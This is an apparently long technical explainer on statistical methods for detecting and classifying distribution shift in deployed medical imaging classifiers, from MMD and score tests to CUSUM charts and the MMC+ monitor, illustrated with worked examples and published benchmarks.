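With hundreds of images nobody can try every division, so software takes a random selection. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), a genetics paper that uses the same test, gives the formula as

p = (1 + number of shuffles with an MMD at least as large) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 3 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the original value, p is 4/1,000. Adding 1 to both numbers includes the real division among the possible ones, so p can never be zero.

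The method keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen limit for any number of images. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) states that this requires exchangeability, meaning that if nothing has changed, every reordering of the pooled images must be equally likely. Medical images often break this condition. A mammography examination usually has four images of the same woman, which resemble each other far more than they resemble other women's images. The real division keeps the four together, but shuffling single images splits them up, so the real MMD tends to be higher than the shuffled values even without a shift. Shuffling whole patients solves this. A similar problem arises if a few clinics supply most of one week's images.

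Computing time can also be a limit, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. A hospital with 500 images a week would not have this problem, but comparing one day of RapidRead's images with a reference set of equal size would involve about 450 million pairs. The similarities can be stored and reused for every shuffle, but adding them up again still takes time. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes a version that needs no shuffling and runs hundreds of times faster, but loses about a factor of √2 in power.

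### Training a classifier to separate old images from new

A third approach is to train a second classifier to decide whether an image comes from the reference set or the monitoring window. If it succeeds on images it was not trained on, the two sets must differ. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label equal numbers of old and new images 0 and 1, shuffle them, train the classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest.

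If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess which set each image came from, and the number of correct answers follows the same distribution as the number of heads in as many coin tosses. With 1,000 test images, an accuracy above about 52.6% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Accuracy is also easier to interpret than an MMD. An accuracy of 99% means that the classifier can tell which set almost every image came from, while 53% means that the sets overlap almost completely.

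Suppose a new machine produces 10% of the images in the window, and each of its images has an unmistakable texture. The best a classifier can do is to call those images new and all others old. It is then right about every old image and 10% of the new ones, for an accuracy of 55%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the chance of detecting such a difference:

power = Φ[(ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²)]

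Here ε is the amount by which accuracy exceeds 50%, n is the number of test images, z is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of detecting the new machine is 94% with 1,000 test images and 41% with 200. If the machine produces only 2% of the images, the chance is 16% even with 1,000 test images.

These figures are for a classifier that has already learned to recognise the texture. That learning also takes images, and images used for training can't be used for the test. A flexible network can find subtler differences than a simple one but needs more training images, so for a small window a simple classifier on top of existing embeddings is often the better choice. An accuracy near 50% may mean that nothing changed, or that the classifier had too little data to find the difference.

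A domain classifier can also succeed for trivial reasons. A network that works directly on pixels may pick up a small text label in the corner or traces of a different file format. RapidRead's archived and newer images went through different file conversions, so a domain classifier might well separate them by their processing history alone. That would be a real difference in P(X), but it could distract from a change in the animals. If images of the same patient appear in both the training and test parts, the classifier can falsely appear to succeed by memorizing which set each patient belonged to. As with the permutation test, dividing the data by patient prevents this.

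*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) cites a study of screening for diabetic eye disease in which a domain classifier detected shifts in image quality, in patients' other illnesses and in demographics. The classifier's scores can also be used to calculate importance weights. Morrison and colleagues obtained theirs from a model that predicted which dataset a case came from.

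### What the summary leaves out

Using more images will not help a test detect a change that the summary of those images leaves out, so the choice of summary matters at least as much as the choice of test.

The simplest summaries each measure one visible property. *A quality assurance framework for real-time monitoring of deep learning segmentation models* (2023) describes a monitor for networks that outline organs on CT scans before radiotherapy. The monitor estimates noise by smoothing the scan slightly and calculating how much the pixels change. It also measures brightness, and it compares codes from an autoencoder to measure general appearance. If the noise measure rises and the others stay level, an engineer has a good idea where to look for the cause. But a hospital has to think of each property in advance, and neither noise nor brightness would reliably detect a change in the breeds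 of dogs.

A detector can also use features from the classifier itself. Most image classifiers compute an embedding and derive the score from it, so if the distribution of the embeddings stays the same, so does the distribution of the scores. These features tend to leave out changes that do not affect the classifier's output, which prevents some needless alarms. However, they can also leave out changes that matter. If a new lung disease produces a pattern that the network never learned to distinguish from healthy tissue, its patients get the same embeddings as healthy people, and both the classifier and any detector that uses its features will miss them.

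Features learned without diagnostic labels depend less on the original task. An autoencoder's code keeps whatever helps to rebuild the pixels, so it represents large structures and overall brightness better than a nodule that covers few pixels. Even a network with random weights can be used to summarise images. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a comparison of methods that included untrained autoencoders, trained autoencoders and the outputs of a classifier.

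Recent work often takes its summaries from foundation models, which need no training at the hospital. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) compares two public collections of skin images using BiomedCLIP, a model trained to match biomedical images with their captions. One collection was taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument with its own light, and the other with smartphones. A linear classifier on BiomedCLIP's embeddings separated the two with a balanced accuracy of 99.1%. The typical distance from an image to its ten nearest neighbours in the dermatoscope collection was 5.5 times as large for smartphone photographs as for held-out dermatoscope images.

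The way the images were taken is a more likely cause of that distance than a different mix of diagnoses, because the ratio was 5.8 even when the comparison used only neighbours with the same diagnosis. A small software update would be much harder to detect than this large, obvious change.

Detecting a scanner change depends on the same sensitivity to scanners that causes trouble in diagnosis, as in the pathology models that Hou and Huang tested. Training a model to ignore scanner and stain makes it better for diagnosis but less useful for this kind of monitoring. A hospital may therefore want to run the test on two summaries, one from the classifier and one from a general model not trained to ignore the scanner.

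The same version of the embedding network has to process both the reference set and the new images. If the supplier updates the network and the hospital keeps the old reference embeddings, the test will show a large shift on the day of the update, even if the scanners and patients have not changed.

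## Detecting change in the model's outputs and telling shifts apart

A deployed classifier turns every image into one or more scores, so a hospital can look for drift by comparing those scores over time, without a second network. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give the example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. For months it detects pneumonia in about 0.1% of X-rays, but in January the rate rises to 5%. The classifier is the same, so the images must have changed. It is harder to tell whether more patients have pneumonia or the X-rays themselves look different.

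### Comparing scores

Lipton and colleagues call the method black-box shift detection because it uses only the classifier's outputs. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) developed the version that later medical studies adopted. This version applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the scores for each class.

Suppose a classifier gives ten reference X-rays pneumonia scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. Ten new X-rays score 0.05, 0.12, 0.18, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.95. The test compares the share of X-rays in each set that score at or below each possible value.

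| Score | Reference images at or below | New images at or below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40% | 10% | 0.3 |
| 0.20 | 60% | 30% | 0.3 |
| 0.30 | 70% | 30% | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | 80% | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 90% | 80% | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The test statistic is the largest gap, here 0.4. Chance alone produces a gap at least this large 42% of the time with ten images per set, but less than one time in a million with 100 images per set.

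A classifier that grades a disease on five levels returns five scores, and testing each at the usual limit of 0.05 would raise too many false alarms. Rabanser and colleagues therefore divide the limit by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction), so at least one of the five p-values has to fall below 0.01 to signal a shift. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% but makes each test less sensitive. For the 41 findings that RapidRead reports, the limit would be 0.0012.

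Score tests are well suited to prevalence shift. If P(X|Y) stays the same, the scores of patients with and without pneumonia each keep their old distribution, and only the proportions of the two groups change. The largest gap between the old and new cumulative score distributions is then the change in prevalence multiplied by the classifier's Youden index at its best threshold. With an index of 0.70, a rise in prevalence from 4% to 20% produces a gap of 0.11. A test with 2,000 reference images and 500 new ones raises an alarm at a gap of about 0.07, so it would usually detect this rise.

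Smaller changes are much harder to detect. A rise from 4% to 8% produces a gap of only 0.028, and 2,000 reference images are too few to detect it reliably, however many new images the hospital collects. The rise in cancer between the two Grampian studies would produce a gap of 0.0017 even with a perfect classifier, and detecting it would take more than a million examinations in each set.

Lipton and colleagues prove that, if P(X|Y) is stable and the classifier can distinguish the classes, any change in prevalence changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs. If P(X|Y) is not stable, the output distribution can stay the same despite a shift. For example, a test on the outputs cannot detect that a hospital has replaced one group of patients with another whose images get the same scores.

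Rabanser and colleagues applied many artificial shifts to datasets of handwritten digits and small colour photographs. With 1,000 new images, the score tests detected 70% of the shifts on average, compared with 61% for the best version of MMD and 51% for a domain classifier. They detected 90% of moderate rotations, displacements and enlargements, but only 40% of the shifts that removed some images of one class. They missed faint noise 90% of the time, even with 10,000 images. Many of the changes they detected easily were crude enough to disturb the classifier too, which probably helps explain their good overall result.

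### A benchmark on retinal images

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) compared the same three approaches on 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients in California. They trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels caused by diabetes, on five levels. Its sensitivity for disease that needs a referral was 66% overall but ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, so a change in the mix of patients could greatly affect its performance. Image quality had less effect. The network correctly graded 89% of excellent images and 84% of those of the lowest acceptable quality, and its sensitivity was about the same on both.

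Koch and colleagues simulated a shift by drawing the new images entirely from one subgroup, such as women or patients with other eye diseases. The domain classifier and their version of MMD, which learns its own measure of similarity, need training images from before and after the shift. The table gives detection rates after training on 1,000 images from each period.

| New images come only from | Domain classifier, 100 test images | Domain classifier, 500 | MMD, 100 | MMD, 500 |
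|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable quality | 81% | 100% | 15% | 42% |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| One ethnic group | 84% | 93% | 35% | 100% |
| Women | 8% | 4% | 12% | 18% |

The score tests need no training images from production. They detected the shift to patients with other eye diseases every time with 100 new images, probably because those diseases also changed the predicted grades. When the new images were too poor for a doctor to interpret, about 50 were enough. For most other shifts, the score tests were weaker than the domain classifier. They failed to detect a shift to only Latin American patients, who already made up about 70% of the reference population. The domain classifier detected that shift almost every time after training on 2,000 images.

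Only the domain classifier detected the change in the proportion of women, and it needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 79%. A hospital with 500 images a week would need more than a year to collect that many. In this case the delay would do little harm, because the grading network had a sensitivity of 66% for both sexes.

Complete replacement by a subgroup is an extreme case. When Koch and colleagues made poor images more common without removing the others, all the tests detected the shift less often, with the largest drops for the score tests and MMD.

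### Scores compared with image features

MMD performed poorly in that benchmark, but its performance depends on how it represents the images. Koch and colleagues had to shrink the images to 96 pixels a side for MMD and train its network on a limited sample. In their study of shift identification, Roschewitz and colleagues instead used embeddings from pretrained networks and a standard Gaussian kernel. They left out domain classifiers because a hospital would have to train a new one for every monitoring window.

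The study used chest X-rays, retinal photographs and EMBED, an American collection of mammograms from six scanners. For each shift, the researchers drew new samples 200 times and counted how often each test reported a shift. With 250 mammography examinations of four images each, the score tests detected only 25% of the changes in the mix of scanners. MMD detected at least 80% with every embedding network except one with random weights.

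Results for PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, show how the two approaches complement each other. Roschewitz and colleagues reported the detection rates for 1,000 new images in their reply to the conference's reviewers.

| Change in the new images | Score tests | MMD on embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia rises from 4% to 20% | 100% | 65% |
| Women fall from 51% to 25% | 5% | 100% |
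| One of two scanners falls from 42% to 25% of images | 75% | 100% |

The 5% for sex is what chance alone would produce. A pneumonia classifier should give men and women similar scores, so its scores barely change when the proportion of women does. The rate for scanners is much higher than on the mammograms, so a scanner change can affect one classifier's scores and leave another's almost unchanged. The advantage reverses for prevalence, where scores do better than embeddings because they mainly reflect the disease, while embeddings also reflect the rest of the image.

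The choice of embedding network mattered most for subtle changes. Networks trained with labels, including the pneumonia classifier itself, failed to detect a fall in the proportion of women from 44% to 25% in a second chest X-ray collection, even with large samples. Self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, detected 85% of the sex shifts on average with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. One self-supervised network trained only on everyday photographs did about as well as those trained on the relevant kind of medical image, and sometimes better, so a hospital could start with an existing network.

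Roschewitz and colleagues combined the score tests with MMD on self-supervised embeddings and applied the Bonferroni correction to all the p-values. With 1,000 images, the combination detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time. False alarms stayed near 5%, except on the mammograms, where the score tests produced somewhat more.

### Identifying the type of shift

An alarm from the combined test does not indicate what kind of shift occurred. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore add a second stage, which needs labels for the reference images but none for the new ones:

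1. Estimate the prevalence of the finding in the new images from the classifier's scores.
2. Resample the labelled reference images until they have that prevalence.
3. Compare the embeddings of the resampled reference set with those of the new images. If they no longer differ significantly, report a prevalence shift.
4. If the embeddings still differ, compare the scores. If the scores differed before resampling but no longer do, report a mixed shift, meaning that both prevalence and the images have changed. Otherwise report a covariate shift.

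Suppose the prevalence of pneumonia rises from 4% to 20% and nothing else changes. The procedure estimates a prevalence of about 20% and resamples the reference X-rays to match. The two sets then look alike, so the procedure reports a prevalence shift. Now suppose a new scanner changes the texture of the images but not the model's scores. The estimated prevalence stays near 4%, so resampling changes almost nothing. The embeddings still differ, so the procedure reports a covariate shift.

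The table gives the average accuracies in the fuller 2024 text, which covers four collections.

| True shift | New images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or site | 500, or 250 mammography examinations | 89% |
| Prevalence together with scanner, site or sex | 1,000 | 85% |

Identification rates for mixed shifts varied widely between datasets. The procedure identified every combination of site and prevalence shift in the retinal images, but only 77% of the combinations of scanner and prevalence shift in PadChest and 79% in the mammograms. The conference version, which leaves out one chest X-ray collection, reports identification rates of 91% for prevalence shifts and 87% for covariate shifts with 500 images.

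If the comparison in step 3 has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it will wrongly find a remaining difference in about one in 20 pure prevalence shifts, so an accuracy of 95% on these shifts is about as high as this design allows. With small samples, the procedure can make the opposite mistake. It takes the lack of a significant difference as evidence that prevalence explains the whole shift, so it can label a real scanner change as a pure prevalence shift when the test is too weak to detect the change.

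Most of the simulated shifts changed the proportions of scanners or sites already in the reference set, so they do not show how the procedure would handle a scanner new to the classifier. For the mammograms, "prevalence" meant the mix of four breast density grades. A change in the frequency of cancer would be far harder to detect because cancer is so rare in screening.

### Estimating prevalence without labels

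Step 1 is the weakest part of the procedure. The simplest way to estimate prevalence without labels starts from the share of images that the classifier flags. If p is the prevalence,

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call this adjusted classify and count. Lipton and colleagues extend it to any number of classes and note that epidemiologists described a version in 1966. For a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a flagged share of 12.8% implies a prevalence of 4%, and one of 24% implies a prevalence of 20%.

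The formula uses the sensitivity and specificity measured on the reference set, so both must still hold for the new images. They do if P(X|Y) is stable, but a scanner change can change P(X|Y). Suppose an update to the X-ray machines raises the classifier's scores, so that sensitivity becomes 90% and specificity 78.75%. At a true prevalence of 4%, the classifier flags 36 of 40 patients with pneumonia and 204 of 960 without it. That is again 24% of the X-rays, so the formula again gives a prevalence of 20%, five times the true figure.

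Roschewitz and colleagues use an estimator from Wen, Betken and Hang (2024), *Class Probability Matching with Calibrated Networks for Label Shift Adaptation*. It makes better use of the scores by using the full probabilities instead of the count of flags. For each candidate prevalence, it reweights the new images to undo the supposed change. The estimate is the prevalence at which the reweighted average score equals the old prevalence. This method still assumes that P(X|Y) is the same in both periods.

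Covariate shift calls for a different estimate of prevalence. If P(Y|X) is stable and the scores are calibrated, the new prevalence is the average score (Tasche, 2022, *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*). Assuming that P(X|Y) is stable instead can give a very different answer from the same images. In the earlier example, the share of X-rays with a hazy pattern rose from 7% to 14%. If P(X|Y) is stable, prevalence has risen from 4% to 20%. If P(Y|X) is stable, 29% of patients with the pattern and 2% of the others still have pneumonia, so prevalence is 6%. The share of hazy X-rays alone can't show which estimate is correct.

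González and colleagues measured how much error results from choosing the wrong estimate, using product reviews instead of images. They trained on reviews, half of them positive, and estimated the share of positive reviews in new samples. When only that share changed, to 75%, averaging the scores was off by 9.8 percentage points, while a leading method that assumes prevalence shift was off by 1.5. They then kept the share at 50% and switched entirely from one product category to another. Averaging was off by 5.5 or 6.5 points, depending on the direction of the switch, and the other method was off by 11.5 or 20.0.

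Tasche proves that a covariate shift in the full data may no longer be one after a monitor reduces the data to fewer numbers, such as flags instead of full scores. This happened in the earlier table of three groups of X-rays, where the group with a 40% probability of pneumonia tripled in size. P(Y|X) stayed the same for every image, but pneumonia cases among the 900 unflagged images rose from 80 to 150, so P(Y|not flagged) nearly doubled. Overall prevalence rose from 17% to 24%. The average score would give the new figure, but the adjusted count would still give 17% because the flagged share stayed at 10%.

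### Shifts the procedure can misidentify

Steps 3 and 4 partly protect against a wrong prevalence estimate. A real prevalence shift changes many features of the images together, in proportions predictable from the labelled reference set. If resampling to the estimated prevalence does not reproduce all of these changes, something else has changed. In 2018, Lipton and colleagues suggested a similar check that reweights the labelled images by the estimated change in prevalence and measures the remaining MMD.

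But a successful check shows only that a prevalence shift could explain the images. Suppose a hospital starts to receive many patients with heart failure whose X-rays look like those of pneumonia patients. If the embeddings do not separate the two conditions, the new images will match a reference set with more pneumonia cases, and the procedure will wrongly indicate a prevalence shift.

The software update that raised the scores could cause a different error, in which the procedure reports a mixed shift although prevalence has not changed. The embeddings would still differ after resampling, so the procedure would correctly detect a change in the images. But it fits its prevalence estimate of 20% to the new scores, so resampling may also remove most of the difference in scores. The full Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison can prevent this error if the update changes the shape of the score distribution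 enough, and a large sample makes that change easier to detect.

A conference reviewer of the study by Roschewitz and colleagues objected that changed outputs could come from poor performance on unfamiliar images rather than from a new prevalence. The researchers replied that scores alone cannot identify the type of shift, which is why they also use embeddings. That is a good reason to prefer their procedure to a test that uses only scores, but it does not correct the prevalence estimate when P(X|Y) has changed. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* treats different imaging equipment as a standard example of such a change, with prevalence staying the same.

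No step in the procedure tests for concept shift. If radiologists revise their criteria while the images stay the same, neither the scores nor the embeddings change, and the procedure reports no shift. If the criteria and the scanners change together, it reports a covariate shift, even though P(Y|X) has also changed. A "covariate shift" result means only that the images differ in ways the estimated prevalence does not explain. The result also does not show whether patients or scanners caused the difference, and Roschewitz and colleagues suggest checking patient and scanner records.

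### Why the wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong remedy

If prevalence really rises from 4% to 20%, the odds of pneumonia rise from 1:24 to 1:4. Correcting the scores with Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds for every image by six, which raises a score of 20% to 60%.

The same correction would make matters worse after the software update, when prevalence is still 4%. The update has already made the scores too high, and the correction would triple a score of 20%, pushing it past a 50% threshold. The classifier would then start to flag patients with that score, adding to the false positives the update had caused. Lowering the scores to match the old scanner's would be a better remedy. But if the hospital did that after a real rise in pneumonia, it would remove flags from patients who need them, as the earlier example of score alignment showed.

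If the procedure mislabels a concept shift as a covariate shift, the usual response would be to reweight the old images or retrain on more images of the kinds that have become common. When the old labels follow outdated criteria, doing so teaches the classifier to apply those criteria more consistently.

Roschewitz and colleagues did not test whether identifying the shift led to better corrections, as another reviewer pointed out. González and colleagues found that adjusting for prevalence can do harm when P(X|Y) changes, and wrote in 2023 that no general method could reliably identify the type of shift. The newer procedure from Roschewitz and colleagues identifies the simulated shifts well, but it depends on an assumption that cannot be fully checked without labels.

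Dolin and colleagues point out that testing for a change in prevalence takes fewer labels than testing for concept shift, because only the frequency of the finding matters. If experts labelled 100 randomly chosen X-rays, they would expect about 4 cases of pneumonia at a prevalence of 4% and about 20 at a prevalence of 20%. That difference is usually large enough to distinguish the software update from the winter outbreak before anyone changes the scores.

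## Running drift tests on a stream of hospital images

A two-sample test limits the chance of a false alarm in a single comparison, but a hospital has to repeat the comparison for as long as it uses the classifier. If nothing has changed, a daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm produces about 18 false alarms a year on average (365 × 0.05). If the daily results are independent, the first false alarm would come after about 20 days on average, and a year without one would be practically impossible.

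The average stays at 18 even if the results on neighbouring days are related, but the alarms then come in clusters. A 30-day window that moves forward each day shares 29 days with the previous one, so one very unusual day can sustain an alarm for weeks. Every test also uses the same reference set. If that set happens to contain slightly too many bedside X-rays, large windows may differ from it significantly on most days of the year, while a hospital with a more representative reference set gets hardly any false alarms.

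Dividing the p-value limit of 0.05 by 365 would reduce the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%. But each daily test would then need a p-value below 0.00014 to raise an alarm, and would miss most moderate changes. This correction also treats each day separately, even though a small shift lasting two weeks is much stronger evidence than the same shift on one day.

### Control charts

Factories have long used statistical process control to monitor production lines, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) applies it to medical AI. A control chart plots one number per day, such as the share of X-rays that a classifier flags, with limits marking its normal range. The aim is to detect real changes as quickly as possible while keeping false alarms below a chosen rate.

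On the simplest chart, the limits lie three standard deviations above and below the mean. If the daily values follow a bell curve, 0.27% of them fall outside the limits by chance, or about one a year. But small changes take a long time to detect. If the mean moves by one standard deviation, a day's value crosses the limit only about 2% of the time, so an alarm takes 44 days on average.

### The cumulative-sum chart

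The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations from day to day. Let xᵢ be the value on day i, μ₀ its normal mean, and k an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart keeps one running sum for rises and one for falls, both starting at zero:

S⁺ᵢ = max(0, S⁺ᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

S⁻ᵢ = min(0, S⁻ᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ + k)

An alarm occurs when S⁺ rises above a limit h or S⁻ falls below −h. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, give σ/2 as a common choice for k and 4σ for h. S⁺ cannot go below zero, so a long run of low values does not delay detection of a later rise.

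Suppose a classifier normally flags 10% of a hospital's 225 daily chest X-rays, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Then k is 1 point and h is 8 points. On day 5, a software update raises the classifier's scores.

| Day | Flagged | Added to the upper sum | Upper sum S⁺ | Lower sum S⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8% | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 12% | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 9% | −2 | 0 | 0 |
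| 5 | 13% | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 14% | +3 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 12% | +1 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 15% | +4 | 10 | 0 |

The upper sum passes 8 on the fourth day of the new software. A 3σ chart would not have raised an alarm by then, because its limits are 4% and 16%.

The next table compares the average number of days to an alarm, assuming the daily values are independent and normally distributed. The CUSUM here uses a limit of 5σ because 4σ would give a false alarm about every 168 days.

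| Rule | No change | Mean moves by 0.5σ | Mean moves by 1σ | Mean moves by 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily test at 5% | 20 | 13 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 3σ chart | 370 | 155 | 44 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, k = σ/2, h = 5σ | 465 | 38 | 10 | 2.6 |

The daily test is the fastest, but staff would probably start to ignore it after a few months of false alarms. The CUSUM detects small, lasting changes much faster than the 3σ chart but detects large ones slightly more slowly, so a hospital may want to use both.

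Zamzmi and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, tried both charts on simulated 60-day streams of 100 images a day. They measured how similar each image's embedding was to the average reference embedding, and charted the daily average. Halfway through, they raised the share of CT slices in the wrong plane from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. The CUSUM raised an alarm two days later. The 3σ chart raised one on day 34, a day or two after the CUSUM. After that, the daily averages mostly stayed just inside the 3σ limits, while the cumulative sum kept moving further from zero.

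In a second stream, the researchers mixed other kinds of image into chest X-rays, and the CUSUM detected the change on the first day. It also quickly detected children's X-rays among those of adults, but had raised some false alarms before the children's images arrived. The CT test was fairly easy because they had trained the embedding network on labelled examples of the wrong planes.

In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) applied a CUSUM to the share of examinations that a breast cancer classifier called negative. This rate can be calculated without labels. The CUSUM detected an abrupt change of 1.5 standard deviations in 5 days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. Both figures are roughly what theory predicts for a limit between 4σ and 5σ. At a small site, 1.5 standard deviations can be a large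 change. If a classifier normally flags 10% of 40 examinations a day, a rise of that size would take the rate to about 17%.

### Tests valid at any stopping time

A CUSUM chart controls the average time between false alarms, but it will raise one if it runs long enough. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it each day by a number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. Staff can therefore check the result every day and stop whenever they like.

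One rule multiplies the stake by 1/(2√p), where p is the day's p-value. P-values of 0.04, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.01 on four successive days give factors of 2.5, 1.67, 1 and 5, so the stake reaches 20.8 on the fourth day and triggers an alarm. An unremarkable p-value of 0.5 reduces the stake by 29%.

The guarantee holds only if each p-value is valid whatever happened on earlier days. Daily comparisons with the same reference set break this condition, because a set that is unrepresentative by chance distorts all of them in the same way. Conformal tests avoid the problem by ranking each new case among all the earlier ones. WATCH, which Prinster and colleagues published in 2025, adds importance weights to a test of this kind. It adapts to mild covariate shifts without raising an alarm, and is designed to distinguish concept shifts from covariate shifts that are too extreme to correct. It needs labels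 for the new cases, so in radiology it can only work as fast as labels arrive.

Long stable periods also delay later detection. Under the simple rule, a typical stake shrinks to about 10⁻³¹ after a year without change. Even if every later p-value were 0.01, the stake would take more than six weeks to reach 20. Resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1 removes this delay and makes the method a kind of CUSUM, but it loses the lifetime guarantee. With this reset, an alarm limit of 365 would guarantee an average of at least 365 days before a false alarm.

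### CheXstray and MMC+

CheXstray, Soin and colleagues' system for chest X-rays, combines image headers, an autoencoder's codes, and the classifier's scores. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare numbers such as age and a chi-squared test to compare categories such as sex, then combines the results into one value. Soin and colleagues found the p-values noisy, so they used the test statistics instead, which measure the size of the difference.

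In its successor, MMC+, Merkow and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a foundation model, so a hospital does not have to train its own network. MMC+ calculates the drift in four steps:

1. Draw two random samples from the reference set, each as large as the monitoring window.
2. Measure the distance from one sample to the window, and subtract the distance between the two samples, which is due to chance.
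3. Repeat this 20 times and take the average.
4. Express the average in standard deviations of the values found for windows within the reference period.

The final value gives equal weight to headers, embeddings and scores. To choose an alarm limit without examples of drift, Merkow and colleagues used Cantelli's inequality. Under this inequality, the chance of a value at least √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean is at most p for a distribution of any shape. For p = 1%, this gives 9.95 standard deviations, which they rounded to 10. The limit is very conservative, since 2.3 would be enough for a normal distribution.

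A test of MMC+ used 90,581 chest X-ray examinations at Massachusetts General Hospital from July 2019 to June 2021, with a 30-day window that moved forward daily. The MMC+ value crossed 10 about 27 days after the state declared a COVID-19 emergency on 10 March 2020. By then, about nine-tenths of the days in the window fell after the declaration. The declaration date only approximates when the images changed, so the true delay could be shorter or longer.

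None of the 234 windows before the declaration produced a false alarm. This is limited evidence, because neighbouring windows share nearly all their images and most of the windows come from the months used to train the classifier or set up the monitor, leaving only about ten weeks of new data. Still, p-values from MMD and from standard tests on the same images regularly crossed their limits without any substantial shift. Some of the researchers work for Microsoft, which develops monitoring products.

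The headers also help explain an alarm. Portable machines took 28% of the images in the reference set and 51% in the test period, a change that staff can understand more easily than a distance between embeddings.

### Fixed and rolling references

A monitor can compare new images with a fixed reference set or with a rolling one, such as the previous month's images. A rolling reference adapts to harmless changes but can miss gradual ones. Suppose a hospital takes 500 X-rays a month and the share from bedside machines starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point each month. The difference between consecutive months is smaller than normal variation, so a rolling comparison would usually miss it. A comparison with the first month's images would easily detect the change after two years, when the share would be 29%.

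A fixed reference set eventually becomes outdated, and the alarm then stays on permanently. Merkow and colleagues suggest choosing a new reference set after the hospital audits the classifier and fixes any problems. When they used the last three months of 2020 as the new reference, MMC+ returned to its normal range. But changing the reference only resets the monitor, so a hospital that skips the audit may stop the alarm while the classifier still performs badly.

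Hospitals must also decide whether each site needs its own reference. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of monitoring a model that predicts from breast MRI whether chemotherapy will eliminate a tumour before surgery. The study used four data sources to represent hospitals and added artificial drift to the model's scores. Four of the methods gave each site its own monitoring program, or agent.

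| Monitor | Reference | Drifted windows detected | False alarms in unchanged windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all sites | Pooled validation data | 55% | 7% |
| One per site | Pooled validation data | 90% | 35% |
| One per site | The site's own validation data | 86% | 14% |
| One per site | The site's first production window | 66% | 20% |
| One per site | Pooled data, gradually adapted to the site | 82% | 21% |

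The central monitor missed nearly half of the drift. Site monitors with a pooled reference produced the most false alarms, probably because the sites had always differed from the pool. Using each site's own validation data as the reference gave the best balance between missed drift and false alarms. The adaptive reference came next and may be more practical for hospitals without local validation data. It updates only after windows without an alarm, which reduces the risk that a sudden change becomes part of the reference.

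All five used a limit of 5%, so even the best site monitor raised almost three times as many false alarms as intended. One site had only 11 reference patients, and results varied widely between simulations, so this is modest evidence for any particular design. Rafael-Palou and colleagues also calculate the share of sites with an alarm at the same time. An alarm at one site suggests a local cause, while alarms at every site suggest an epidemic or a new version of the model.

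### Small sites and separate monitors

A longer window gives a more precise comparison but takes longer to fill with changed images. Merkow and colleagues found this trade-off when they repeated their analysis with windows of 15 and 45 days. The right length depends on how many images a site produces. The RapidRead network would collect 500 images in less than an hour, Massachusetts General Hospital in about four days, and an average RapidRead clinic, with 30 images a week, in about 17 weeks. Such a clinic could use a CUSUM, which can add each image as it arrives, or pool its images with those of clinics that have the same machine and software.

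Separate monitors can show changes that would be lost in an average. At Massachusetts General Hospital, MMC+ rose and stayed high in the emergency department after the pandemic began. In an operating room at the hospital's ambulatory centre, the number of examinations fell, the uncertainty of the measure grew, and no images arrived for 50 days, but there was no lasting drift. In Grampian, a separate chart for each mammography unit would have shown a jump at each software update, whereas a combined chart would have shown a series of smaller steps.

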